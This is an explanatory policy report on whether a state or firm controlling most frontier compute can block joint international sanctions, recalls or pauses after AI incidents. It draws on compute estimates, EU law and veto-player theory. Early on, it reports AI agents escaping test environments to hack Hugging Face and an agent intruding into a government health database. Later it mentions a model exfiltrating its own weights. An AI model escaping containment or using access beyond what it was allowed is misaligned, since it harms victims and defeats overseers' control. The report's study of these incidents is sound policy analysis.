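# Whether a dominant holder of frontier compute can block coordinated international responses to AI incidents

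## AI incidents, the possible responses, and what compute has to do with them

An AI incident is an event in which the development or use of an AI system causes harm or a serious breach. When the harm crosses borders, governments may want to act together to fine the firm responsible, withdraw the model from use, or quickly contain the damage. The most capable models depend on frontier compute, meaning the chips and data centres able to train or run them. Most of it is in the United States, under the control of a few firms. The holder is the state or firm that controls most of this compute, or controls the models built on it. The host state is the state whose law binds the firm. Can other states still carry out a joint response if the holder refuses to help?

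Two incidents in 2026 gave the question some urgency. Both involved AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (NYU Center on International Cooperation, 2026) describes both incidents. On the day of the Australian disclosure, the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned at the meeting that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

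### Compute, models and weights

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. During a language model's training, chips run huge amounts of text through the model, compare its guess at the next token (a word or piece of a word) with the actual one, and adjust the weights slightly to improve the next guess. Leading models are trained on tens of trillions of tokens over periods that can exceed 100 days, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's HAI institute.

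Running the finished model takes additional compute because each user request needs a fresh calculation with the weights. A single calculation takes little compute, but a popular product receives so many requests that it occupies a large fleet of chips for as long as people use it. Developers also use compute for research, as Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the hardware behind AI, notes in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*.

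Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents. The H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia, is rated at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. In its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Epoch AI divides the 8-bit speed of any other chip by that figure. Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 trillion, counts as about two-thirds of an H100. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents.

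These counts are rough estimates. OpenAI said it had about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated the mix of Nvidia chips that much power could run and arrived at 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A second calculation, based on OpenAI's reported spending on rented computers, gave 1.64 million. The agreement is reassuring, but outsiders are inferring the number of chips from power capacity and reported rental spending.

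According to Epoch AI, cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Some of these companies also sell access to the same models through their own services, on machines the developer may not control day to day. The model's developer, the owner of the chips and the seller dealing with the customer can therefore be three different firms, and an order to switch the model off may have to go to more than one of them.

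Developers provide access to their models in two main ways. They can keep the weights on servers that they or a partner control and let customers send requests over the internet through an API (application programming interface), which returns answers without exposing the weights. Or they can publish the weights for download, after which anyone with enough chips can run, copy and alter the model. Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models from 2025. API access was the most common arrangement, with 45 models, and unrestricted downloadable weights came second. If something goes wrong, whoever operates the servers can shut off an API within hours, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

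### What counts as an incident

The definition with the widest international backing comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states that sets common policy standards. In *Name it to tame it*, the OECD defines an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads "directly or indirectly" to one of four harms:

- injury or harm to people's health;
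- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

If the harm is only potential, the OECD calls the event an AI hazard.

The European Union's 2024 AI Act uses a narrower term, "serious incident", because the term carries legal duties. *Article 3*, as published by the European Commission, defines it as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Unlike the OECD's definition of an AI incident, it does not mention harm to communities or the development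 of AI systems. The OECD has a separate category of "serious AI incident" with thresholds much like the European ones. The two bodies therefore largely agree on which incidents are serious, but the OECD's broader term also covers less serious ones.

Suppose a regional rail company uses an AI agent, which a foreign developer serves through an API, to help draw up timetables. One morning the agent misreads an instruction and locks the dispatchers out of their control software. Trains stand still for nine hours. Nobody is hurt, no equipment breaks, and by evening the staff have restored everything from a backup.

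By the OECD's definition this is plainly an AI incident, since a malfunction disrupted critical infrastructure. Under the AI Act it probably isn't a serious one. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts disruption of social and economic activities as serious, so the nine hours may well clear that bar, but the disruption must also be irreversible. The Commission's examples are of another order: physical infrastructure that someone has to rebuild, a rail junction out of action for years, essential records that nobody can reconstruct. If the backup had failed and the company had lost records of that kind for good, the same morning would qualify. (Where the answer isn't clear within two days, the draft tells the firm to send in a first report anyway.)

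The choice of definition determines who learns of an event and how soon. A developer could choose not to disclose the nine-hour stoppage without breaching its duty to report serious incidents, while a neighbouring government that follows the OECD's wording would already be asking for an explanation. From here on, "AI incident" has the broad sense, which is more useful for considering what states may want to do. The term also covers serious breaches, such as an agent entering a computer system without authorisation, even before anyone has assessed the damage.

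### Three kinds of response, and the steps each goes through

A coordinated response is a set of measures that several states take together after an incident. It can include sanctions, recalls and emergency measures. A sanction is a penalty, such as a fine, a trade measure or a criminal charge. A recall takes a model out of use, in one market or everywhere. EU law distinguishes "withdrawal", which keeps a system from reaching the market, from "recall", which disables a system that customers already have. This report uses "recall" for both, because closing access to a model behind an API has both effects. An emergency measure is a fast step to contain harm, such as a pause, a shared warning, a patch (a correction to software) or an investigation.

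Each response has to go through roughly the same steps. Somebody notices the incident, somebody traces its cause, an authority decides what to do, somebody carries out the decision, and somebody enforces it if the people concerned don't comply. European law is a convenient example because it names an actor for nearly every step.

The victim is often the first to notice an incident. In the rail case, the dispatchers know within minutes. EU cybersecurity rules, summarised in the European Commission's draft, require operators of essential services to send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives developers longer. Makers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do many kinds of task, have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure,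 five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harms. These periods start only when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The Code is also voluntary, and a developer may choose another way to meet its legal duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

A separate duty covers "high-risk" systems, which are those used for sensitive purposes such as hiring or credit scoring. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, this duty will not apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

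**Tracing the cause.** The developer knows things about the cause that nobody else does. The rail company can see which commands reached its software, but not what went on inside the model, which safeguard failed, or whether other customers have had the same fault. Under both the Code and the AI Act, the firm under suspicion produces much of the evidence. The Code asks its signatories for a root cause analysis, which need not be in the first report, covering the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any failure of the safeguards. Updates follow at least every four weeks while the incident is open, and the complete report is due up to 60 days after it ends. For high-risk systems, *Article 73*, in the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider (the AI Act's word for the developer or seller) to investigate its own system. Until it has told the authorities, the provider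 may not alter the system in ways that could spoil a later inquiry.

**Deciding** how to respond is up to public authorities. A national regulator that receives a report about a high-risk system has seven days to take appropriate measures. For general-purpose models, the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides. Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, in the Commission's current text, it may "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission's AI Office can first open a structured dialogue with the provider, and if the provider offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. These powers were scheduled to start on 2 August 2026, so they are very new.

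Under Article 93, the Commission asks for a measure and the provider carries it out. Officials in Brussels cannot directly shut down a model that runs in a data centre in Texas, so their leverage depends on what they can do to the firm if it refuses. The division of labour looks different for other measures.

| Measure | Who decides | Who carries it out | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine, criminal charge or trade measure | A regulator, prosecutor or government with jurisdiction over the firm or its trade | The same authority | Courts and agencies wherever the firm has money, staff or sales |
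| Recall in one market | That market's regulator | The developer and its cloud partners, who close access there; local customers, who stop using the model | The regulator, through penalties or an order to block the service |
| Recall everywhere | The developer or the host state | The developer and its cloud partners; for downloadable weights, every person with a copy | The host state, as far as its law extends |
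| Pause in training or testing | The developer or the host state | The developer, or the owner of the data centre | The host state |
| Shared warning, or a patch to the victims' own systems | Victims, security agencies, software makers | The same people | Usually nobody has to |

The rest of the argument is about which of these steps the holder is indispensable to, meaning that the response fails without its consent or help. A developer can be the quickest or best-informed party at some step and still be replaceable, if others can do the job more slowly or less well. The rail company, for example, could reconstruct much of what happened from its own records, and it could cut the agent off without asking anyone.

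### Released models and models under test

The example so far has been a product with paying customers, but an incident can also come from a model that its developer has never released and is still testing on its own machines, as with the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The OECD's definition clearly covers such incidents because it mentions the development of AI systems as well as their use, but product law is much harder to apply to them.

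According to the European Commission, the EU's rules on general-purpose models apply to providers that place a model on the EU market, wherever they are established. Article 3 defines placing on the market as the first time a firm makes the model available in the Union, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before then. A regulator can't recall a model that was never on the market. Signatories to the Code of Practice, however, promise to track and report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", and the Code's list of cybersecurity breaches includes a model copying its own weights out of the company, which could happen well before release. It is not obvious how that promise fits with the exclusion in Article 3 for a model that no European customer has ever used.

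Incidents can also be harder to notice and trace when the model is still being tested. A released model has customers who complain and keep their own records. When a model under test causes an incident, the victim may see an intrusion from an unknown source and nothing that points to AI, while the records that would explain it are in the developer's systems. The developer may also be slow to realise that its own test is the cause.

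Other states have fewer options here. The developer can stop the test, and the host state can order it to, but a foreign government has no direct way to do either. It can still help victims fix the vulnerability the agent exploited and warn others who have the same one. It can also try to penalise the firm for damage done on its territory, since liability for a break-in need not depend on whether the agent was for sale. Restricting access to its market, its main tool against a released model, works only indirectly in this case, through any other products the firm sells there.

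## What it means to dominate frontier compute

About 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, according to an October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, an online index of its research. This is the best available estimate of where the chips are, but it does not establish who controls them, because a data centre can stand in one country, belong to a company from a second and run models for a customer from a third.

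Johor, in southern Malaysia, has several data centres like this. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, a November 2026 article from a newsletter on China and technology, describes two large ones run by DayOne. One customer, a technology company with a short-video platform, provides 69% of DayOne's revenue. According to ChinaTalk, this customer is probably the Chinese firm ByteDance. Since November, shipping more advanced chips to these sites has required a US government licence. Control of the sites is therefore split among Malaysia, which could cut the power, the tenant, which could stop a model, and Washington, which could prevent the sites from getting better hardware.

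"Dominance" can refer to where the chips are, who owns them, who uses them, who holds the weights of the leading models, or whose law binds the owner. The United States leads on all five, but by very different margins.

### Where the chips are

Epoch AI derived the 72% from customs records of where chips and servers were shipped and from data on what countries produce at home. The figure covers the whole period, and the American share has risen recently. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter item that relays Epoch's numbers, puts the American share of new compute at 60% to 63% a year between 2022 and 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. New capacity is doubling about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so the latest shipments make up much of the total and will probably raise the overall share further.

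An earlier estimate from Epoch AI gave the United States about 75% and China 15% as of May 2025. It used a different method, adding up the known clusters (groups of chips that work together as one machine) in each country. Such a count depends on what outsiders can learn about each site. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch's cluster data, treats the Chinese values as a lower bound because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. The difference between 15% and 10% is therefore poor evidence that China's share fell. Both methods put nearly three-quarters of the total in the United States, and that agreement is more informative. Everyone else is far behind. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the European Union's share below 5%.

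These figures count all AI chips, including the many that rank adverts and videos. Frontier compute is narrower, since training a leading model takes a very large cluster. China's position looks weaker on that measure. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

### Does any single firm dominate?

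Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It divides chip makers' sales among the buyers to get these figures. Nvidia has disclosed that its top four or five customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI splits that half among them using analysts' estimates and the customers' capital spending.

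The 71% and 72% figures are close only by coincidence. The first is based on which company owns the compute and the second on where the compute is located, and American companies own a good deal of compute in other countries. "Ownership" is also used loosely here. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes chips to a technology company even when outside investors own part of the data centre, and it always attributes rented chips to the company renting them out.

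Google is the largest owner of AI compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts its holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, with almost 4 million of those coming from its own TPU chips. But about half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic, a direct competitor. Its research lab, Google DeepMind, ends up with about as much compute as OpenAI.

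| Developer | Compute used, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta's AI lab | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million | none given | xAI, now part of SpaceX |

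The first four rows are estimates that Epoch AI published in September 2026. Some of them involve a lot of guesswork. For DeepMind, Epoch assumed what share of Google's machines the lab gets, and it considers anything from a third to two-thirds plausible. The Anthropic figure is based mainly on a memo in which OpenAI gave its investors an estimate of Anthropic's capacity.

The xAI figure is from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which put OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute at 10% to 15%. The range is wide partly because nobody knows how quickly new chips go into service. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of them were running by then, or about 12 million if it takes six. Taken at face value, the amounts in the table add up to a little over 6 million,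 which is nearly 40% of the 16 million and about half of the 12 million.

No firm is close to dominating compute as the United States does. The five big owners compete for the same customers and could match the American share only by acting together, whereas a government can give them all the same order at once.

This could change, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry as a whole. Epoch AI gives a deliberately naive example in which two developers together start with 20% of the world's compute and grow it a third faster than everyone else. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. But they would hit limits on chip production and investor funding long before then.

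A developer doesn't need a large share of the world's compute to matter in a particular incident. If its model caused the harm and it keeps the weights private, only the developer and the cloud companies that serve the model can shut off access everywhere, even if the developer uses just 1% of the world's chips. Google's quarter of the world's compute gives it no comparable power over a model that runs on other companies' machines.

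### Why estimates of China's share differ

Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute by Epoch AI's count, about half of China's share in the location data. Smuggled chips probably account for most of the gap. The ownership count includes chips that Nvidia, AMD and Huawei sold to mainland Chinese customers but leaves out chips that reached China in breach of American export controls.

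Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It uses two methods. The first starts with indictments and news reports about chips that went missing from legitimate supply chains, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowers that total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raises it by much more to allow for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of all smuggling. This gives about 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of dealers in banned chips inside China, where reporters have found dozens, by the volume a typical dealer sells. This gives about 700,000. The two estimates overlap a lot, but both rely on a guess about how much went undetected.

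Just over 5% of 20 million is a little more than a million H100-equivalents. Adding the smuggled chips brings China to about 1.7 million, or 8% to 9% of the world total. The low and high ends of the smuggling estimate would put its share at 7% and 13%, so the two sets of figures are compatible. Customs records may also include some of the smuggled chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a pattern that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. The remaining difference could be due to error or to timing, as the location data cover six more months.

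Neither figure credits China with the chips its companies rent abroad. The location data list a rented machine in Johor under Malaysia, and the ownership data list it under the company that owns it. ChinaTalk estimates that rented machines abroad make up about a fifth of the compute available to Chinese firms, and a third of what they can use to train the most advanced models. That third is equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s, about as much as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. The estimate is shaky. In April, ChinaTalk had put the rented share of the total at more than a third. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, its article from that month, put China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents but warned that the number was reliable only to within an order of magnitude.

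China's share also depends on the unit of measurement. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts its share of ownership at about 11%, measured by the electricity the chips draw. Banyan Hill reports that China received 18% of the chips supplied worldwide, but that these provided less than 10% of the computing power. Many are Huawei chips or slower Nvidia chips designed to comply with export controls, and they do less work per chip and per watt.

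H100-equivalents compare only the peak calculation speed of chips, but running a model also depends on memory and on how fast chips can exchange data. When Epoch AI took these factors into account in November 2026, it found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for plain compute. Counting in H100-equivalents may therefore understate the advantage of whoever buys the newest chips.

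### What a state's legal reach adds

American law applies to chips on American soil, whoever owns them, and to companies based in the United States, even when they build data centres abroad. It therefore covers more than 72% of the world's compute. How much more is unclear, because Epoch AI's ownership data don't record where each company keeps its chips.

Authority over the company is especially useful for a recall or a pause. If a developer's home government orders a withdrawal, the developer can remove the model from every data centre it uses, in any country, as long as it controls the weights and its cloud partners cooperate. A foreign regulator can use only the leverage it has in its own market.

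The American government also has leverage over data centres that no American company owns, because they depend on chips that need an American export licence. A rule issued on 16 November 2026 requires a licence to supply any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Existing operators have ninety days to obtain one, or they face restrictions on future exports. The rule does not let American officials switch off the chips already in Johor, but an operator that hopes to expand has good reason to comply.

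The same rule requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to Malaysia and four other countries, but it exempts buyers headquartered in the United States if the exporter reports its shipments every month. The US government therefore accepts a company's nationality as a substitute for checking each delivery. Informal pressure can also work. In early November, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent after US officials expressed concerns.

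ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the new rule, which so far doesn't stop a Chinese firm from renting chips in Virginia. The rule also exempts recommender systems, the software that selects which videos people see, and a firm renting chips, such as ByteDance, could try to interpret that exemption very broadly.

The United Arab Emirates is the obvious test of whether a country can dominate compute by hosting data centres. G42, an Emirati company, is to build a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and operate it with American firms. The campus would have more than twice OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that, if it reaches full size around 2030, it could hold 20 million H100-equivalents, as much as chip makers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

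Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a country hosting such a site can inspect the building, tax the operator, insist on local partners and require that data stay in the country. But it does not gain control of the models that foreign firms train there, and any version running locally falls behind if the developer stops sending updates. They also suggest that a country or bloc with even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute could do real damage by threatening to take it offline, much as oil exporters can by threatening to cut supply.

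The comparison with oil is limited because developers can move their models. Closing the Abu Dhabi campus would stop whatever was running there, which may be enough in a local emergency, but the developer would still have the weights and could run the model on machines elsewhere. Renting those machines could be expensive. Epoch AI reports that rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. The Emirates could penalize an American firm for refusing to cooperate, but they couldn't carry out the firm's part of the response themselves.

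### Leading in models, with or without the chips

Model weights can't be divided into percentage shares, so analysts usually measure a lead in models by how long competitors would take to catch up. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the American lead over China is about six and a half months. By the institute's calculation, American developers have roughly 16 times as much compute for training, which alone should give them a lead of about 13 months, but Chinese developers recover around half of that through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The estimate is rough and reported second-hand, but it illustrates how loosely a lead in chips translates into a lead in models.

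The gap is even smaller in some comparisons. On Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, the top American model had 1,503 points in March 2026 and the top Chinese model had 1,464. If the scores work like chess ratings, people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time.

A developer can lead in models while owning hardly any chips. OpenAI and Anthropic both do this by renting compute from companies that could in principle cut them off. A country could also lead in models with relatively few chips. In February 2025, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 came within five Arena points of the best American models, despite China's much smaller stock of chips. If a later Chinese model took the lead and then caused an incident abroad, China would be the host state, and the American share of the world's compute would give Washington no access to the weights or the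 developer's records. That share would help only if the developer had rented American-controlled machines to serve its foreign customers.

Downloadable models also weaken the holder's position. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and published the weights soon afterwards. A joint American and British assessment found it significantly weaker than the latest American models at cyber tasks, so the best closed models are still ahead in the area where incidents are most worrying. The six-and-a-half-month gap is between American and Chinese models rather than closed and downloadable ones, but it is a reasonable stand-in because so many leading Chinese models are downloadable. If it is about right, a capability that only American companies could offer in July will be available for anyone to download by the following January or February. After that, ordering the withdrawal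 of the American model would no longer remove the capability from circulation.

Serving a downloaded model to millions of people takes a large fleet of chips, so the American lead in compute limits how widely others can use these models. But a government that lost access to American models in a dispute could fall back on downloaded models. The European Union's share of compute, though less than 5%, could be close to a million H100-equivalents, about as much as Meta's AI lab was using at the end of 2025. Some of those chips, however, belong to the American companies with which it might be in dispute.

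## What it means to block a response

Suppose the rail company's AI agent locks dispatchers out again, this time in a dozen countries, and their regulators agree to take the agent out of use. The developer's home government thinks they are overreacting and refuses to join them. Whether the refusal matters depends on what the regulators want to achieve and what they need from that government to do it.

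A holder blocks a response if it withholds its consent or help, the response then fails or never happens, and the response would have achieved its aim if the holder and everyone else had cooperated. Assuming that everyone else cooperates lets the definition cover cases where two parties refuse at once. If a pause needs both the United States and China and both refuse to join, each is blocking it, even though neither could make it succeed by joining alone. A holder that refuses to help with a recall is not blocking it if the recall would have failed anyway because thousands of people had already copied the weights.

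Abstaining differs from blocking because the other governments still get what they wanted. If their regulators only want the agent out of their own rail networks, they can order local companies to stop using it, and the home government's absence makes little difference.

Delay can block a response when there is a deadline. A developer that hands over its records three weeks late slows down an investigation. But if attackers are already exploiting a flaw and regulators need the records that week to stop them, the same delay blocks the response.

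An outsider can also undermine a response that goes ahead. Barrett (2006), in *Critical Factors for Providing Transnational Public Goods*, gives the example of the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty on greenhouse gases that the United States declined to ratify. The treaty then needed Russia's ratification to enter into force, and Russia ratified it. But Barrett expected that without the United States the treaty would make no material difference to the amount of greenhouse gas in the atmosphere. The United States therefore blocked the response if the aim was to reduce that amount, but not if it was to bring a treaty into force.

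Deterrence differs from blocking, though the two can look the same from outside. Deterred governments have everything they need to respond but give up because they fear what the holder will do to them, such as imposing tariffs or cutting off access to its models. They can still decide to respond and accept the harm, or share it among themselves, whereas governments that lack the developer's records can't obtain them just by deciding to act.

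### The argument and its premises

The case for thinking that a holder can block a response has four premises:

1. The response needs some resource, such as chips, records, a signature or access to a server.
2. The holder controls that resource.
3. Nobody else can provide a substitute in time.
4. The holder refuses to provide it.

If all four are true of the same resource, the response fails. Controlling most of the world's chips doesn't by itself let the holder block a fine, because a court doesn't need chips to fine a developer.

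A coalition that expects to be refused a resource can sometimes choose a goal that doesn't require it. Withdrawing the rail agent worldwide requires access to the developer's servers, but withdrawing it from a dozen national rail networks requires only that the companies running those networks comply, and it may prevent most of the harm.

The holder may not control the resource, because "the holder" can mean a government or a firm, and the two can disagree. A developer that worries about its European customers may hand over its records even though its own government has refused to cooperate, unless domestic law forbids it. Control also ends permanently when a developer publishes a model's weights.

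Whether the others can find a substitute depends on the resource and on how long they can wait. Chips are very hard to replace. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that the figure could be around 1% by 2028 if Huawei has no access to foreign memory. Models are easier to replace. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best downloadable model in October 2026, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. That delay is far too long for a government trying to contain an attack this week, but perhaps acceptable for one preparing for the next attack. A substitute can also be good enough even if it is worse than the original. For example, the rail company's own records may be enough for a regulator that only has to justify switching the agent off.

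The holder's refusal may be the least stable of the premises. The economist Mancur Olson, who studied why groups often fail to act in their common interest, observed that a member whose participation everyone else needs can bargain for bribes. The holder may therefore be refusing in order to get a better offer. Suppose a recall would cost the holder's country $30 billion in lost business and spare it $20 billion of harm, while sparing other countries $60 billion. The holder would lose $10 billion by agreeing, so it refuses. But the others could pay it $20 billion and everyone would be better off. A deal is harder to reach when several parties can hold out in the same way, since each has a reason to wait for a better offer. Olson saw no likelihood that such a group would get what it wanted.

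Threats of sanctions can also persuade a country to drop its refusal. In a *Book Review* (2009), Anomaly describes Barrett's comparison of Kyoto with the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. Once enough countries had signed the Montreal Protocol, it imposed trade sanctions on those that stayed out or broke the rules. The sanctions did more damage as membership grew, so joining became the better choice. Kyoto applied to only 38 wealthy countries and gave the rest a reason to let others do the work. Anomaly thinks this comparison is incomplete because the ozone chemicals had cheap and effective substitutes, while replacing fossil fuels was expensive. Likewise, in a recall, a developer that can switch its customers to last month's version of the model gives up much less by agreeing than one that has to close its main product.

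### Vetoes over decisions and over their execution

In political science, *Veto Players* (Tsebelis, 2002) defines a veto player as an individual or collective actor who has to agree before policy can change. Some veto players get their position from a constitution, like the US Senate. Others get it from political circumstances, like a party whose votes keep a coalition government in office.

A compute holder has no constitutional veto over what foreign regulators decide. Its position is closer to that of the coalition party, because the others need it only as long as circumstances stay as they are. But a coalition party can prevent a decision, while a compute holder may only be able to prevent others from carrying one out. For example, a dozen regulators can lawfully decide on a worldwide recall, but the only company able to perform it may refuse.

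When several governments have to agree, the number of vetoes can be a poor guide to how hard agreement will be. Suppose the United States, China and the European Union are negotiating the length of a pause in training, and there will be no pause unless all three agree. The United States would most like 10 days, China 20 and the European Union 30, and each prefers outcomes closer to its favourite. The United States would accept anything under 20 days, because 20 is as far from its favourite as zero is. China would accept anything under 40 and the European Union anything under 60, so all three would accept a pause of less than 20 days.

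Tsebelis calls this range of acceptable changes the winset of the status quo. Removing China's veto wouldn't enlarge it, because China's preferred pause lies between those of the other two. In his terms, the other vetoes absorb China's. The outcome still depends on who makes the proposal. If the European Union can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it will propose 19 days, while the United States would propose 10. If the United States prefers no pause at all, the winset is empty and no proposal can pass, however well it is drafted.

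A veto only protects the status quo. Tsebelis quotes the Roman historian Livy on the tribunes of the plebs, who were losing respect because they could use their veto to protest while the other side held executive power. A host state could similarly keep its developer's servers running but be unable to prevent foreign governments from ordering their own companies to stop using the model.

The status quo can also work against the holder. If a country approves foreign models for only a year at a time, a model leaves the market unless the country renews its approval, so the developer needs the country's consent to stay.

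### Sum, weakest link and best shot

The damage a refusal does depends on how the parties' efforts combine. Economists had traditionally assumed that individual contributions to a public good simply add up. (A public good is something that benefits everyone, including those who don't pay for it.) Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, analysed two other possibilities. If *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are the contributions and *X* is the amount the group ends up with, the rules are:

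- **Sum:** *X* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ
- **Weakest link:** *X* = the smallest of the *x*'s
- **Best shot:** *X* = the largest of the *x*'s

Suppose three countries contribute 72, 10 and 18. The group ends up with 100 under the sum rule, 10 under the weakest-link rule and 72 under the best-shot rule. If the largest contributor drops out, these fall to 28, 0 and 18. If the smallest drops out instead, they become 90, 0 and 72. So even a very small participant can make a weakest-link effort fail, and a large country has no special power to block it.

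Barrett illustrates the sum rule with emissions cuts, which help equally wherever they happen. Disease eradication follows the weakest-link rule, since it fails if even one country does not eliminate the disease. The polio vaccine was a best-shot good, developed in the United States and then available to everyone.

Hirshleifer notes that under the weakest-link rule each participant has "a veto on the total". Surprisingly, he finds that groups come closer to their best outcome under this rule than under the sum rule, and that they do worst under best shot. Nobody can leave the work to others if the lowest contribution determines the result, whereas under best shot everyone can hope that somebody else will do it. Harrison and Hirshleifer found the same pattern in laboratory experiments (*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*).

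The theory is less reassuring for AI incidents than it sounds, because it is about people who want the result but are tempted to leave the effort to others. A government that considers a pause a mistake doesn't want the result, so it has no reason to contribute to a weakest-link effort.

The responses to an AI incident fall under different rules, and some change category with their aim:

| Response | Rule | Effect of the holder's refusal |
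|---|---|---|
| Fines and trade measures | Sum, because losses in different markets add up | Less pressure on the firm, but the other penalties remain |
| Recall in several markets | Sum | The model stays available in the holder's market |
| Recall everywhere, weights still private | Best shot, but only the developer or host state can take it | The recall fails |
| Recall everywhere, weights already downloaded | Weakest link | The recall fails, as it would if anyone else with a copy refused |
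| Pause to slow down AI development in general | Sum | A smaller slowdown |
| Pause to keep a dangerous capability from appearing anywhere | Weakest link | The pause fails if the holder can still develop the capability |
| Warning, investigation or writing a patch | Best shot | Little, if someone else has the evidence and the skill |
| Installing a patch | Mostly sum | Its own systems stay exposed |

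In a best-shot effort, one party's success is enough, but if only one party is able to act, it can veto the effort. The worldwide recall of a private model is an example, because only the model's holder can carry it out. An investigation is usually not open to a veto, since several governments and security companies may be able to find the cause, some more slowly than others.

Patches don't fit the weakest-link rule neatly. A hospital that fails to install one remains a place where an attacker can get in, but it doesn't cancel the protection of every hospital that did. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) studies a milder version of the rule, called weaker-link, which describes this better. A pause is also an unusual contribution, because it consists of not doing something. In *Why cooperate?*, Barrett gives such "mutual restraint" its own chapter, apart from the three rules.

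### How much compute a pause has to cover

Shares of compute are most useful for assessing a pause that aims at a general slowdown, because such a pause follows the sum rule. Assume the United States has 72% of frontier compute, China 10% and all other countries 18%, in line with Epoch AI's figures for where the chips are. A pause that everyone except the United States joins then covers 28% of frontier compute, while one that everyone except China joins covers 90%.

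Suppose the pause succeeds only if its coverage reaches some threshold. A party can act alone if its own share reaches the threshold, and it has a veto if everyone else's combined share falls short.

| Coverage needed | Who can act alone | Who has a veto | Smallest group that succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | United States | United States | United States (72%) |
| 80% | Nobody | United States | United States with China (82%) or with the others (90%) |
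| 85% | Nobody | United States; the others as a bloc | United States with the others (90%) |
| 95% | Nobody | United States; China; the others as a bloc | All three (100%) |

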